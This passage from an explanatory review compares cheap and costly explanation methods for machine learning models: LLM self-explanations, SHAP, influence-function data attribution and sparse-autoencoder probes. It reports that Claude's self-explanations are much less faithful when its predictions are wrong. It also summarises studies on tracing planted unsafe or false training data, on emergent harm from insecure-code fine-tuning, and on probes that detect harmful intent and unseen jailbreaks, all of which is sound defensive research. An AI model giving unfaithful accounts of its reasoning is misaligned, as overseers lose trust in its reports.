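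Claude's self-explanations were much less faithful when its prediction was wrong. With the simplest prompt, faithfulness on the removal measure differed by 0.47 between right and wrong predictions, more than any average difference between methods. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt reduced this gap to 0.09. The other two models and the post hoc methods showed little or no gap. Claude's gap matters because people often want an explanation when they suspect a mistake.

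### Using a cheap explanation to guide an expensive one

Teofili and colleagues also built a hybrid, ELLMER, which uses the unreliable self-explanations to choose which features a post hoc method will test. It collects a self-explanation with each of the three prompts and keeps the features that most often rank near the top. For word-level explanations, ELLMER starts with five words, which have 32 possible subsets, compared with about 137 billion for all the words in a 37-word pair of records.

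The hybrid was almost as faithful as the full methods, which had a small but statistically significant lead across all of Teofili and colleagues' tests. When they paired the hybrid with CERTA, the post hoc method with the strongest results, its faithfulness differed from CERTA's by 0.01 on average. In their results, they report that the hybrid used one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens, though in their abstract they say at most one. A tenfold saving would reduce the cost of a one-dollar explanation to about ten cents.

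Bad self-explanations can still guide ELLMER well because the important features only need to appear somewhere among the candidates. The post hoc method then corrects their order. If all three self-explanations omit a feature that drove the answer, ELLMER will usually omit it too, much as Focus-LIME can lose a clause that its small model discards. ELLMER adds features when the candidates' total score is too low, but those scores also come from the self-explanations.

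### Checking that an explanation depends on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. The heatmaps should change, because random weights contain nothing the network learned. Those from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals, produced nearly the same outlines as before, much like a simple edge detector. Integrated gradients, which takes more computation than a plain gradient, had no advantage over it on this check. Its heatmaps still showed the outline of the picture because the method multiplies the gradients by pixel values.

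Later work made the check look less decisive, suggesting that a failure is a reason to suspect an explainer but a pass is little evidence of fidelity. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some failures could come from the tasks and not the explainers. For example, if every picture shows one object on an empty background, almost any heatmap will highlight the object, whatever the network has learned. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative, noisy maps can pass easily. They also noted that strong signals from the lower layers survive when only the upper layers are random, so a correct explanation may not change much.

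*AnswerMap* applies a similar check to the input. The method's agreement score was exactly 0.5 with a blank picture and 0.475 with a picture from a different example, both close to chance. The map therefore depends on the picture, not just on the wording of the question. Both checks take only a few extra explanations, so anyone can do them before running a full fidelity test.

### Where extra computing stops helping

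For the sampling methods discussed earlier, more model calls bring the estimate closer to its target. Other methods can get worse with more calls. AnswerMap's inventors varied the number of strips and scored each map by how many standard deviations its value at the spot the model pointed to was above the map's average. A grid of six rows and six columns took 12 calls and scored 1.46. A 40 by 40 grid took 80 calls and scored 0.22, because the strips were too thin for the model to recognise anything in them. Combining a 3 by 3 grid with a 5 by 5 grid took 16 calls and scored 1.50. Adding finer grids brought the total to 82 calls and lowered the score to 1.27.

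An exact solution may also add little. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compared two ways of finding linear explanations that use only a few features. The first, an exact solver, can prove that its answer is the best fit to the sampled data. It took seconds on small and medium problems but could not provide that proof on the largest. The second, an approximate algorithm, was much faster, and the two methods' scores on the main measure of quality rarely differed by more than a few hundredths.

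In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP with gradient methods inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. They trained two small classifiers on those features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used each method to score how much every feature contributed. Then they changed the features one at a time inside GPT-2 Small and measured how far each change shifted its prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

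For the classifier with a hidden layer, the size of SHAP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.279 with the size of the measured effects. The correlation was 0.278 for integrated gradients with 50 steps and 0.197 for a single gradient multiplied by the input. Xie and Al-Moubayed couldn't distinguish the last of these from zero after correcting for the number of tests. SHAP had no advantage over integrated gradients, and all three correlations are weak. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested one small model on one task and give no running times with these results.

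For the linear classifier, the methods can't differ. It computes a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the order of the features doesn't matter. With weight w_j and baseline x̄_j, all three explainers return

$$\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

so anyone with a linear model can skip both the 50 steps and the sampling.

The linear classifier's raw weights, which require no explainer, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the measured effects, while SHAP had −0.054, but this is weak evidence about SHAP on single predictions. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged SHAP's signed scores over 2,000 reviews, and their baseline was the average of 100 other reviews from the same collection. By the formula above, the averaged score is the weight times the difference between the average of the 2,000 reviews and the baseline. That difference is mostly sampling noise, so the sign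 of the averaged score is mostly noise too. When they scored each review separately, SHAP's correlation with direction was positive, at about 0.14.

SHAP beat the raw weights in a test with a known answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to neutral sentences and checked whether each method could pick out the features that changed. SHAP and the gradient methods scored 0.792, where 0.5 is chance, and the raw weights scored 0.610. When the edit removed a sentiment word instead, every method scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word shifts many features slightly, but none enough to detect.

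The comparison also shows that agreement between explainers is poor evidence that they are faithful. SHAP and the two gradient methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects. A bank that ran KernelSHAP to confirm a cheaper method's result could be paying to repeat the same error. The low correlations may partly reflect the test's design, because the explainers described the small classifiers while the test measured GPT-2's own behaviour. Even a perfect explanation of a classifier could score badly if GPT-2 used the features differently.

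### Do the tests favour methods that resemble them?

Many fidelity tests work much like the methods they judge. Occlusion hides a patch and records how far the forecast moves, and Zheng and colleagues score it by doing the same with the top patches. The gradient methods instead follow the overall size of the forecast. The ranking could therefore reflect occlusion's resemblance to the test rather than any difference in fidelity.

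In some cases, a method resembles the measure so closely that its score is settled in advance. CERTA copies values from another record until the model's answer flips, and Teofili and colleagues count an edit as valid if it flips the answer. As expected, CERTA scored 100% on every dataset and model, because it had already checked its edits. The post hoc methods still have a real lead over self-explanations on this measure, since their edits do flip the answer as claimed. But part of what the more expensive methods provide is this checking, and a user could get some of it by asking for a self-explanation and testing it with one extra model call.

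AnswerMap's results follow the same pattern. It queries the model about whether an object is in each strip, and the agreement test uses nearly the same question, where the object is. On that test AnswerMap beat occlusion by 0.824 to 0.649. On the deletion test, which is more like occlusion than AnswerMap, AnswerMap led by only about five percentage points on the smallest model and by less than one on the other three. The two methods are probably about equally faithful, and AnswerMap needs a quarter as many calls.

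A method can also score well by ignoring a rule that its rivals follow. Koriche and colleagues require their linear explanations to reproduce the model's output exactly for the person concerned:

$$w \cdot x = f(x)$$

They call this anchoring. LIME doesn't require it, so it can choose from a larger set of explanations. Suppose an explanation can use only one feature, whether the debt ratio is low, and the model gives 0.9 to the applicant who asked for the explanation and 0.5 to three similar applicants. All four have low debt ratios, so the explanation must give them the same score. Without anchoring, the best score is the average, 0.6, with a mean squared error of 0.03. With anchoring, the score must be 0.9, and the error is 0.12. The unanchored explanation has a quarter of the error but gives the wrong score for the applicant who asked.

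Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes had a lower error than their methods over the surrounding inputs, and their measurements indicate that the missing constraint accounts for this. They prefer a measure they call relevance error, which is how much the model's output for the applicant differs from its output for other inputs to which the explanation assigns the same total. Their methods consistently beat LIME on this measure, but they designed the methods to do well on it, so this comparison also favors their methods.

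The two measures are provably linked. For an anchored explanation with at most k features, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the error over the surrounding inputs, where a higher σ means a tighter neighbourhood. With five features and σ at 2, the factor is about 1.9, so a low error over the surrounding inputs guarantees a fairly low relevance error. If the neighbourhood covers all inputs equally, σ is 0 and the factor for five features is 32, so the bound guarantees very little.

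Even a perfectly faithful explanation can get a low score. Zheng and colleagues included DLinear, a forecaster that computes a weighted sum of past values, so its attributions are exact. These attributions scored between 0.39 and 0.84 because DLinear relies on the whole series, and no small set of patches can reproduce its forecast. Such scores can compare explanations of the same model, but across models they also depend on how few patches are enough to reproduce each forecast. The built-in explanation's lead over explanations of rival forecasters is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than its lead over occlusion on its own model.

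The best evidence against the objection comes from a test that doesn't hide any of the input. Zheng and colleagues generated artificial series, planted a bump in each that determines its future values, and checked whether each explainer ranked the bump above the rest of the series. In one version they added a decoy, a noisier copy of the bump that also helps to predict the future values but doesn't cause them. The table shows the results, with chance again at 0.5.

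| Method | Short bump | Bump with decoy | Gradual trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in explanation | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.566 |
| Saliency | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.602 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 |

Occlusion still led the post hoc methods in all three versions, so its good results don't depend entirely on a test that resembles it. The methods' scores were closer together, though, and the order below occlusion changed. ExtremalMask, near the bottom of the earlier table, came second among the post hoc methods on both versions with a bump, partly because it was given the amount of the series that mattered. Saliency and integrated gradients again had similar scores, despite the large difference in the computing they need. On a separate measure of precision, occlusion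 scored 0.711 for the short bump and the built-in explanation scored 0.471, because the built-in explanation tends to include patches around the planted part.

Planted answers have their own weakness, as Baer and colleagues noted. When Zheng and colleagues trained their forecaster with a weaker penalty on the information it used, it relied on the decoy. The built-in explanation's score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, although the explanation may well have been faithful to what the model had learned.

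The objection is therefore partly right, but it doesn't strengthen the case for methods that need more computing. The explainers that most resemble deletion tests, such as occlusion, LIME and the mask searches, repeatedly alter the input and generally need more computing than a plain gradient. If the tests are biased, they favor these methods, whose true advantage is probably smaller than the published scores suggest.

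## Is it worth tracing a prediction back to its training data?

Tracing a prediction back to its training data is worth the computing time mainly for people who need to know what removing some of that data would change. People who only want to find training text that resembles an output can often do as well by searching for shared words or similar embeddings, which takes seconds or minutes instead of hours.

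### The ideal answer and its cost

Suppose the bank wants to know which past borrowers' records led its model to decline the applicant. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining: delete one record, train the model again and see how far the applicant's score moves. With 100,000 records and a model that trains in one minute, doing this for every record takes 69 days. Nearly all of that time goes into retraining, which the bank only has to do once because it can reuse the retrained models for other applicants.

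Retraining a language model once for every training example left out is impractical. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (trained further) an eight-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 conversations for *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of training data attribution. Each run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so leaving out each conversation in turn would take about 27 years on that processor.

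Even then, the answer would be noisy. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of deleting each of 50 texts, one at a time, from a set of 1,024. It repeated each deletion with 50 random seeds, so testing 5% of a tiny dataset took 2,500 training runs.

Leave-one-out retraining also misses the influence of redundant data. If the model learns the same pattern from ten records, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so all ten score near zero. Retraining on many random subsets avoids this, because some subsets lack most of the ten. A regression on the results then estimates each record's contribution.

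Researchers also use such runs to test methods that need less computation. For each subset, they add up a method's scores for the examples in it. They check whether these totals rank the subsets in the same order as the outputs of the retrained models. The rank correlation is called the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Li and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five models on each, so this test alone took 500 training runs.

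### Influence functions and cheaper substitutes

Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation on the finished model:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here g_z and g_q are the gradients of the loss on training example z and on the prediction q, both taken with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how strongly the training data hold the parameters in place. H⁻¹ converts the example's pull on the parameters, g_z, into a movement, and g_q converts that movement into a change in the loss on q. A positive score means that training on z made q more likely.

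A toy model predicts the same loss for every loan, the average of past losses. Four past loans lost 1, 2, 3 and 6 thousand dollars, so it predicts 3. Deleting the last loan lowers the prediction by 1, to 2. With squared error, that loan's pull is 6 − 3 = 3 and H is 4, so the formula estimates a drop of 3/4 = 0.75. The formula is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight, and deleting a quarter of the data is a big change. With 100 loans, the estimate would be off by 1%.

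GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and would fill 60 petabytes. Every practical method therefore leaves something out. The times in the table come from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They are for scoring 500 documents for 200 predictions of a four-billion-parameter model, using one A100 graphics processor for every method except BM25.

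| Method | How it scores a training example | What it leaves out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Influence formula, with a simplified Hessian for each layer | Retraining, and interactions between layers | 2.9 hours |
| TRAK | Influence formula on compressed gradients | Much of the detail in each gradient | 20 minutes |
| TracIn | Gradient products, added up over eight saved checkpoints | The inverse Hessian | 3.2 hours |
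| Embedding similarity | Similarity of the model's internal activations for two texts | Gradients | 2 minutes |
| BM25 | Shared words, with rare words counting more | The model | 5 seconds |

TRAK multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix, which in this case reduced it from 130 million numbers to as few as 4,000 while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. At that size, the matrix TRAK has to invert has 16 million entries. TracIn uses a simpler formula but takes longer because it computes every gradient at eight stages of training. Many researchers use only the final model, which takes about an eighth of the work.

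Leaving out the inverse Hessian can reverse the ranking of two training records. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The prediction's gradient is (1, 1), record A's is (5, 0) and record B's is (0, 1). The plain gradient product scores A at 5 and B at 1. The influence formula also divides each parameter's contribution by its curvature, so it scores A at 0.05 and B at 1. A has the larger gradient, but it has little effect because the high curvature keeps the first parameter from moving much.

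Li and colleagues measured how much this matters on GPT-2 small, using about 233,000 training passages and 487 predictions to explain. LoGRA is a relative of TRAK that compresses each layer separately.

| Method | LDS | Stored gradient data | Time for 487 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large version | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
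| LoRIF, small version | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Embedding similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Dropping the inverse Hessian from LoGRA saved 13 minutes of preparation and one second per batch, but lowered the LDS by four-fifths. EK-FAC scored 26% higher than LoGRA but took about 340 times as long, because it recomputes the training gradients for every new batch of predictions. EK-FAC's score of 0.394 is still a weak correlation, although chance differences between the retrained models keep any method from reaching 1.

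### Storage as a cost of its own

LoGRA avoids EK-FAC's long waits by computing the training gradients once and keeping them on disk. Reading them back takes up 96% of the time LoGRA needs to explain a batch of predictions. More detailed gradients take up more space but raise LoGRA's LDS, which was 0.137 with 36 GiB, 0.214 with 144 GiB and 0.312 with 575 GiB.

LoRIF compresses the stored gradients further. After the random projection, an example's gradient for one layer is a grid of numbers. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used a version of LoRIF in which the grid is 32 by 32, or 1,024 numbers. LoRIF stores only one column of 32 numbers and one row of 32, for a total of 64, and multiplies them together to approximate the grid.

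A single column and row would capture the whole grid if every row were a multiple of the same row. Real gradients are less regular, and on GPT-2 small a single column and row captured only 30% to 38% of the grid's squared size. LoRIF makes up for this by starting from a much finer grid. With 17 GiB, it came close to the LDS that LoGRA reached with 144 GiB. Keeping the same fine grids in full would have raised the LDS from 0.207 to 0.353 but taken 2,298 GiB.

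Retraining larger models takes too much compute, so Li and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the original output became. For a seven-billion-parameter model with 2.2 million training examples, LoRIF cut storage from 1,639 GiB to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 predictions from 13 minutes to 36 seconds. The gain in likelihood fell slightly, from 0.55% to 0.50%. Both methods first needed 68 hours to compute the training gradients. A researcher would therefore wait almost three days to trace even five outputs, but with LoRIF, tracing another 1,000 would take less than a minute.

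Reddy and colleagues reduced the one-off computation by using gradients from only the last four blocks of the network, so that the backward pass stops early, and by dropping the inverse Hessian. This let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. They argue that the Hessian is unnecessary when only the ranking matters, but the two-parameter example shows that including it can change the ranking. Better evidence for their method comes from their filtering experiment. Removing the 20% of examples that most resembled unsafe answers in gradient space lowered the success rate of an automated attack on the fine-tuned models by up to 22%, a larger reduction than filtering with a language model as the judge achieved.

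### Where gradients beat the cheap baselines

Of the several tasks in DATE-LM, gradient methods did worst at choosing training data. In one experiment, each method picked 100,000 web documents from a pool of a million to continue training a one-billion-parameter model. The model then averaged 50.26% on seven standard tests with the documents picked by either BM25 or gradient similarity, and 49.83% with a random selection. Gradient similarity multiplied the total computing by 11. A small classifier that rates how educational a page is added only 7% to the computing and did best, at 50.63%.

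In a similar test on fine-tuning data, two gradient methods did not beat the average random selection in general knowledge, mathematics or logic. A form of embedding similarity averaged 63.0% across the three, compared with 61.8% for random selection, and used about half as much computing as the gradient methods. However, choosing data is a different problem from explaining an output, because it depends on what the model still has to learn rather than on what it learned from.

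Another task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe conversations hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. Jiao and colleagues scored how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 as a perfect score. On the eight-billion-parameter model, embedding similarity scored 0.989, while LESS, a refined form of gradient similarity, scored 0.627. When they added polite refusals of harmful requests to the data, the scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372, because both methods confused the refusals with unsafe answers. Wildguard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, scored above 0.8 both with and without the refusals.

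The order of the methods changed when they deleted the 30 conversations that each method ranked highest, in the version without refusals, and retrained the model. Deleting the conversations LESS picked led to the lowest rate of seriously unsafe answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.7 to 8 percentage points over the next-best method. The results are noisy, and in one case deleting the conversations picked by embedding similarity raised the rate from 60% to 74%. Still, LESS is unlikely to have done better than the three other methods in all nine combinations by luck.

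The last task is to trace false beliefs back to the training data. Jiao and colleagues planted errors in the data, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada" in some records, and collected questions to which the model consistently gave the planted answer. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the table shows how many of the responsible records each method placed in its top 50, and how often the model still gave the false answer after being retrained without that method's top ten records per entity.

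| Method | Responsible records found | False answers after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| Embedding similarity | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| LESS | 49.1% | 23.0% |
| BM25 | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Gradient product | 22.6% | 32.5% |

Gradient and embedding similarity were equally good at finding the records, but deleting the examples gradient similarity picked nearly eliminated the false answers. The advantage was smaller on a one-billion-parameter Llama model (10% against 28%) and almost absent on Pythia, a model of the same size (12.7% against 13.3%). More computation did not reliably help. On the small Llama model, EK-FAC took ten times as long as gradient similarity, found fewer of the records and left more false answers.

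### Why studies disagree about BM25

BM25 did poorly on that task but easily won on FTRACE, an older collection of factual questions with known supporting texts. Jiao and colleagues found that BM25 placed 87% of FTRACE's supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 26% for gradient similarity and 4% for LESS. They explain that FTRACE's questions share many words with the supporting texts, while their planted errors break that overlap. BM25 also beat gradient methods in two other studies, according to Yu and colleagues. These benchmarks differ in their documents, questions and tasks, so it is hard to tell what causes the disagreement.

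Yu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark whose properties they could change separately. They taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as that a function called f2 always returns v2. They asked it to complete "The output of f2(67) is", wording that appeared in no document about f2. If N documents teach a fact, a method's score is the share of those documents that appear among the N it ranks highest.

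The first cause they tested was redundancy. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. However, the amount of repetition also changed, because every model trained for about 1,000 steps. A model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. A low score may also correctly estimate the effect of deleting a redundant document, since 49 others contain the same fact.

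The second cause was distractors, which are sentences that copy the question's wording but concern another function, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2". They reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero and lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 still scored well because the name f2 is a rare word that appears only in the supporting documents. This makes the benchmark unusually easy for BM25, which would do poorly if the documents described f2 without naming it.

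The third cause is that the usual scores cover whole documents, although only a few words in each one teach the fact. If three tokens out of 240 score 4 and the rest average zero, the document's average is only 0.05, which is easy to lose in noise. The standard training loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, the gradients satisfy

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

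where the log-odds loss is −log[p/(1 − p)]. After training, the model may predict "v2" with a probability of 0.99, so the standard loss multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. The words from which the model learned the fact then count for almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the plain gradient product scored 0.01. The token change alone raised this to 0.30, the loss change alone to 0.35, and both together to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average. Changing the loss needs no extra passes through the model, so a method that uses the log-odds loss can beat one that needs more compute but doesn't use it. Scoring tokens separately is slower, taking nearly three times as long for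 LoGRA and its relatives with 500 documents.

### Finding similar text or predicting the effect of removal

The disagreement about BM25 matters less to someone who wants to find a source than to someone who wants to change the model. A text can state a fact that the model may have learned from other texts. On FTRACE, LESS was worse than BM25 and embedding similarity at finding texts that state the facts, and found only 4% of them for the largest model. But the texts it did pick had more effect on the model's answers. Deleting its top ten and retraining lowered accuracy to 29%, compared with 39% for BM25's picks and 40% for those of embedding similarity.

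Extra computation also helped more with removing documents than with finding them. With both of the changes described above, the plain gradient product found the documents behind invented functions almost perfectly, as EK-FAC did. But when Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from a version of FTRACE and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 46% using EK-FAC's rankings and by 23% using the gradient product's. For TRAK, changing only the loss increased the drop from 8% to 40%.

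The methods that need less compute are not good substitutes for gradient methods across a whole dataset. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Rankings from different kinds of method, such as those based on gradients and those based on shared words, generally agreed little, though the level of agreement depended on the task. This doesn't establish which kind is right, but it means an auditor can't use BM25, a shared-word method, to predict what a gradient method would return.

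Gradients can also connect texts that have almost nothing in common on the surface. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues measured how similar the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples were to those of such answers. For a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, too low to filter individual examples reliably.

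The bank may need none of the more computationally demanding methods. If it only wants to show a loan officer similar past borrowers, a similarity search is enough. To find out whether a suspicious batch of records affected the decision, it can retrain the model without the batch, which takes one minute in the earlier example. This measures the batch's combined effect directly, and it works even if the model is a tree ensemble without useful gradients. Repeating the test with a few different random seeds would show whether the prediction changes more than it usually does between runs.

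## Do costly methods for reading a model's internals beat simple ones?

When people know in advance which property they want to detect, such as harmful intent in a user's message, methods that need more computing have not beaten simple ones. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations, usually does at least as well as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and takes a tiny fraction of the computing. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, although simpler methods now match them on some of those tasks too.

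### Training a probe and training an SAE

Suppose the bank runs a chatbot on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google with about nine billion parameters, and wants to know when a customer is asking for help with fraud. As the model processes a message, each layer produces a list of 3,584 numbers, called activations, for every token.

To train a linear probe, the bank labels about 1,000 messages as fraud (1) or harmless (0), runs the model on them, and saves one layer's activation x at the last token of each message. It then fits a weight vector w and a constant b, which turn an activation into a probability of fraud:

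$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

This is ordinary logistic regression. With y as the label and μ as a penalty that keeps the weights small, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]+\mu\|w\|_2^2$$

An SAE needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a long list f(x), in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

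$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of f(x) are called latents, and σ sets the small ones to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the activation. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_0$$

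where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active latents. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With only the first latent active, the squared error is 1. With both active it is zero, but the count rises from one to two. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, so the SAE does better with both. If λ is 2, they are 3 and 4, so it does better with one. A higher λ gives a shorter list and a worse copy.

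Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept the model uses. To find out what a latent means, they read the texts that activate it or ask a language model what those texts have in common. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement of the same project, *Gemma Scope*, describes a latent that is active on idioms such as "hit the nail on the head".

### How much computing each one takes

The table compares one probe with one SAE of 131,072 latents, both for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. The probe is trained on 1,024 messages of up to 1,024 tokens each. The probe's training time is a rough estimate, and the SAE's is based on the 45 milliseconds that Lieberum and colleagues needed for each batch of 4,096 activations.

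| | Linear probe | One SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 1,024 | None |
| Tokens the model must read | Up to 1 million | 8 billion |
| Stored activations | 15 megabytes | 100 tebibytes |
| Parameters to train | 3,585 | 940 million |
| Training time | Seconds on a laptop | One day on eight TPUv3 chips |

The probe's largest cost may be the labels. At 30 seconds per message, labelling 1,024 of them takes over eight hours.

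Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind also puts the computing at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the computing used to produce distillation labels, the outputs of a larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. The two figures are compatible if Gemma 2 9B took about a third more computing to train than GPT-3.

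GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a forward pass through Gemma 2 9B takes roughly 18 billion per token. A fifth of GPT-3's training compute is enough to run Gemma 2 9B on more than three trillion tokens, or to collect the activations for about three million probes like the one in the table.

Lieberum and colleagues stored activations on disk to save computing, because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings without generating the activations again. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them.

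The next release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), was larger still. It covers the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. It includes transcoders, which imitate the computation inside a layer instead of copying its activations, and versions that span several layers. The number of parameters in these multi-layer versions grows with the square of the number of layers, because a latent in one layer can write to its own layer and every later one. With four layers there are 10 combinations of reading and writing layers, and with 26 there are 351. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders, which span the whole model, only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

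### Detecting a property with a name

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether this computing leads to better probes. They collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and they repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

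Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. It was reasonable to expect this to work, because an ordinary probe has 3,584 weights and can easily fit accidental patterns in a small training set. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer weights with which to fit such patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. They first chose from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network, and then chose again with SAE probes added. Each time, they took the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would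 have given the SAEs an unfair advantage.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe scored highest on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. For noisy labels, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because they couldn't use corrupted validation data to identify the better method.

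SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had a near-perfect AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. It mostly responded to the English words rather than to the concept of a living room.

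The number of latents in the SAE barely affected the results, although training an SAE with a million latents on 16 billion tokens takes about 250 times as much arithmetic as training one with 16,000 latents on four billion. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that reconstruction error, which SAE developers try to reduce, may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

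An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. That study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while the probes built by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. To test whether this difference explained the advantage, Kantamneni and colleagues tried using the highest value on 60 of their tasks. The table shows the results.

| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probe reads | SAE probe wins |
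|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Either, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

More than half of the SAE probes' apparent wins disappeared once the ordinary probe could also use the whole text. This version of the ordinary probe has only about 7,000 weights, and it learns one direction that determines how much each token counts and another that determines what to extract from it.

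### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom helped create Gemma Scope, reached a similar result. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including those with jailbreaks, which are text meant to get around a model's refusals. The test set included 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

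A linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they did well on prompts similar to that data, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected the latents to beat the probe there. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

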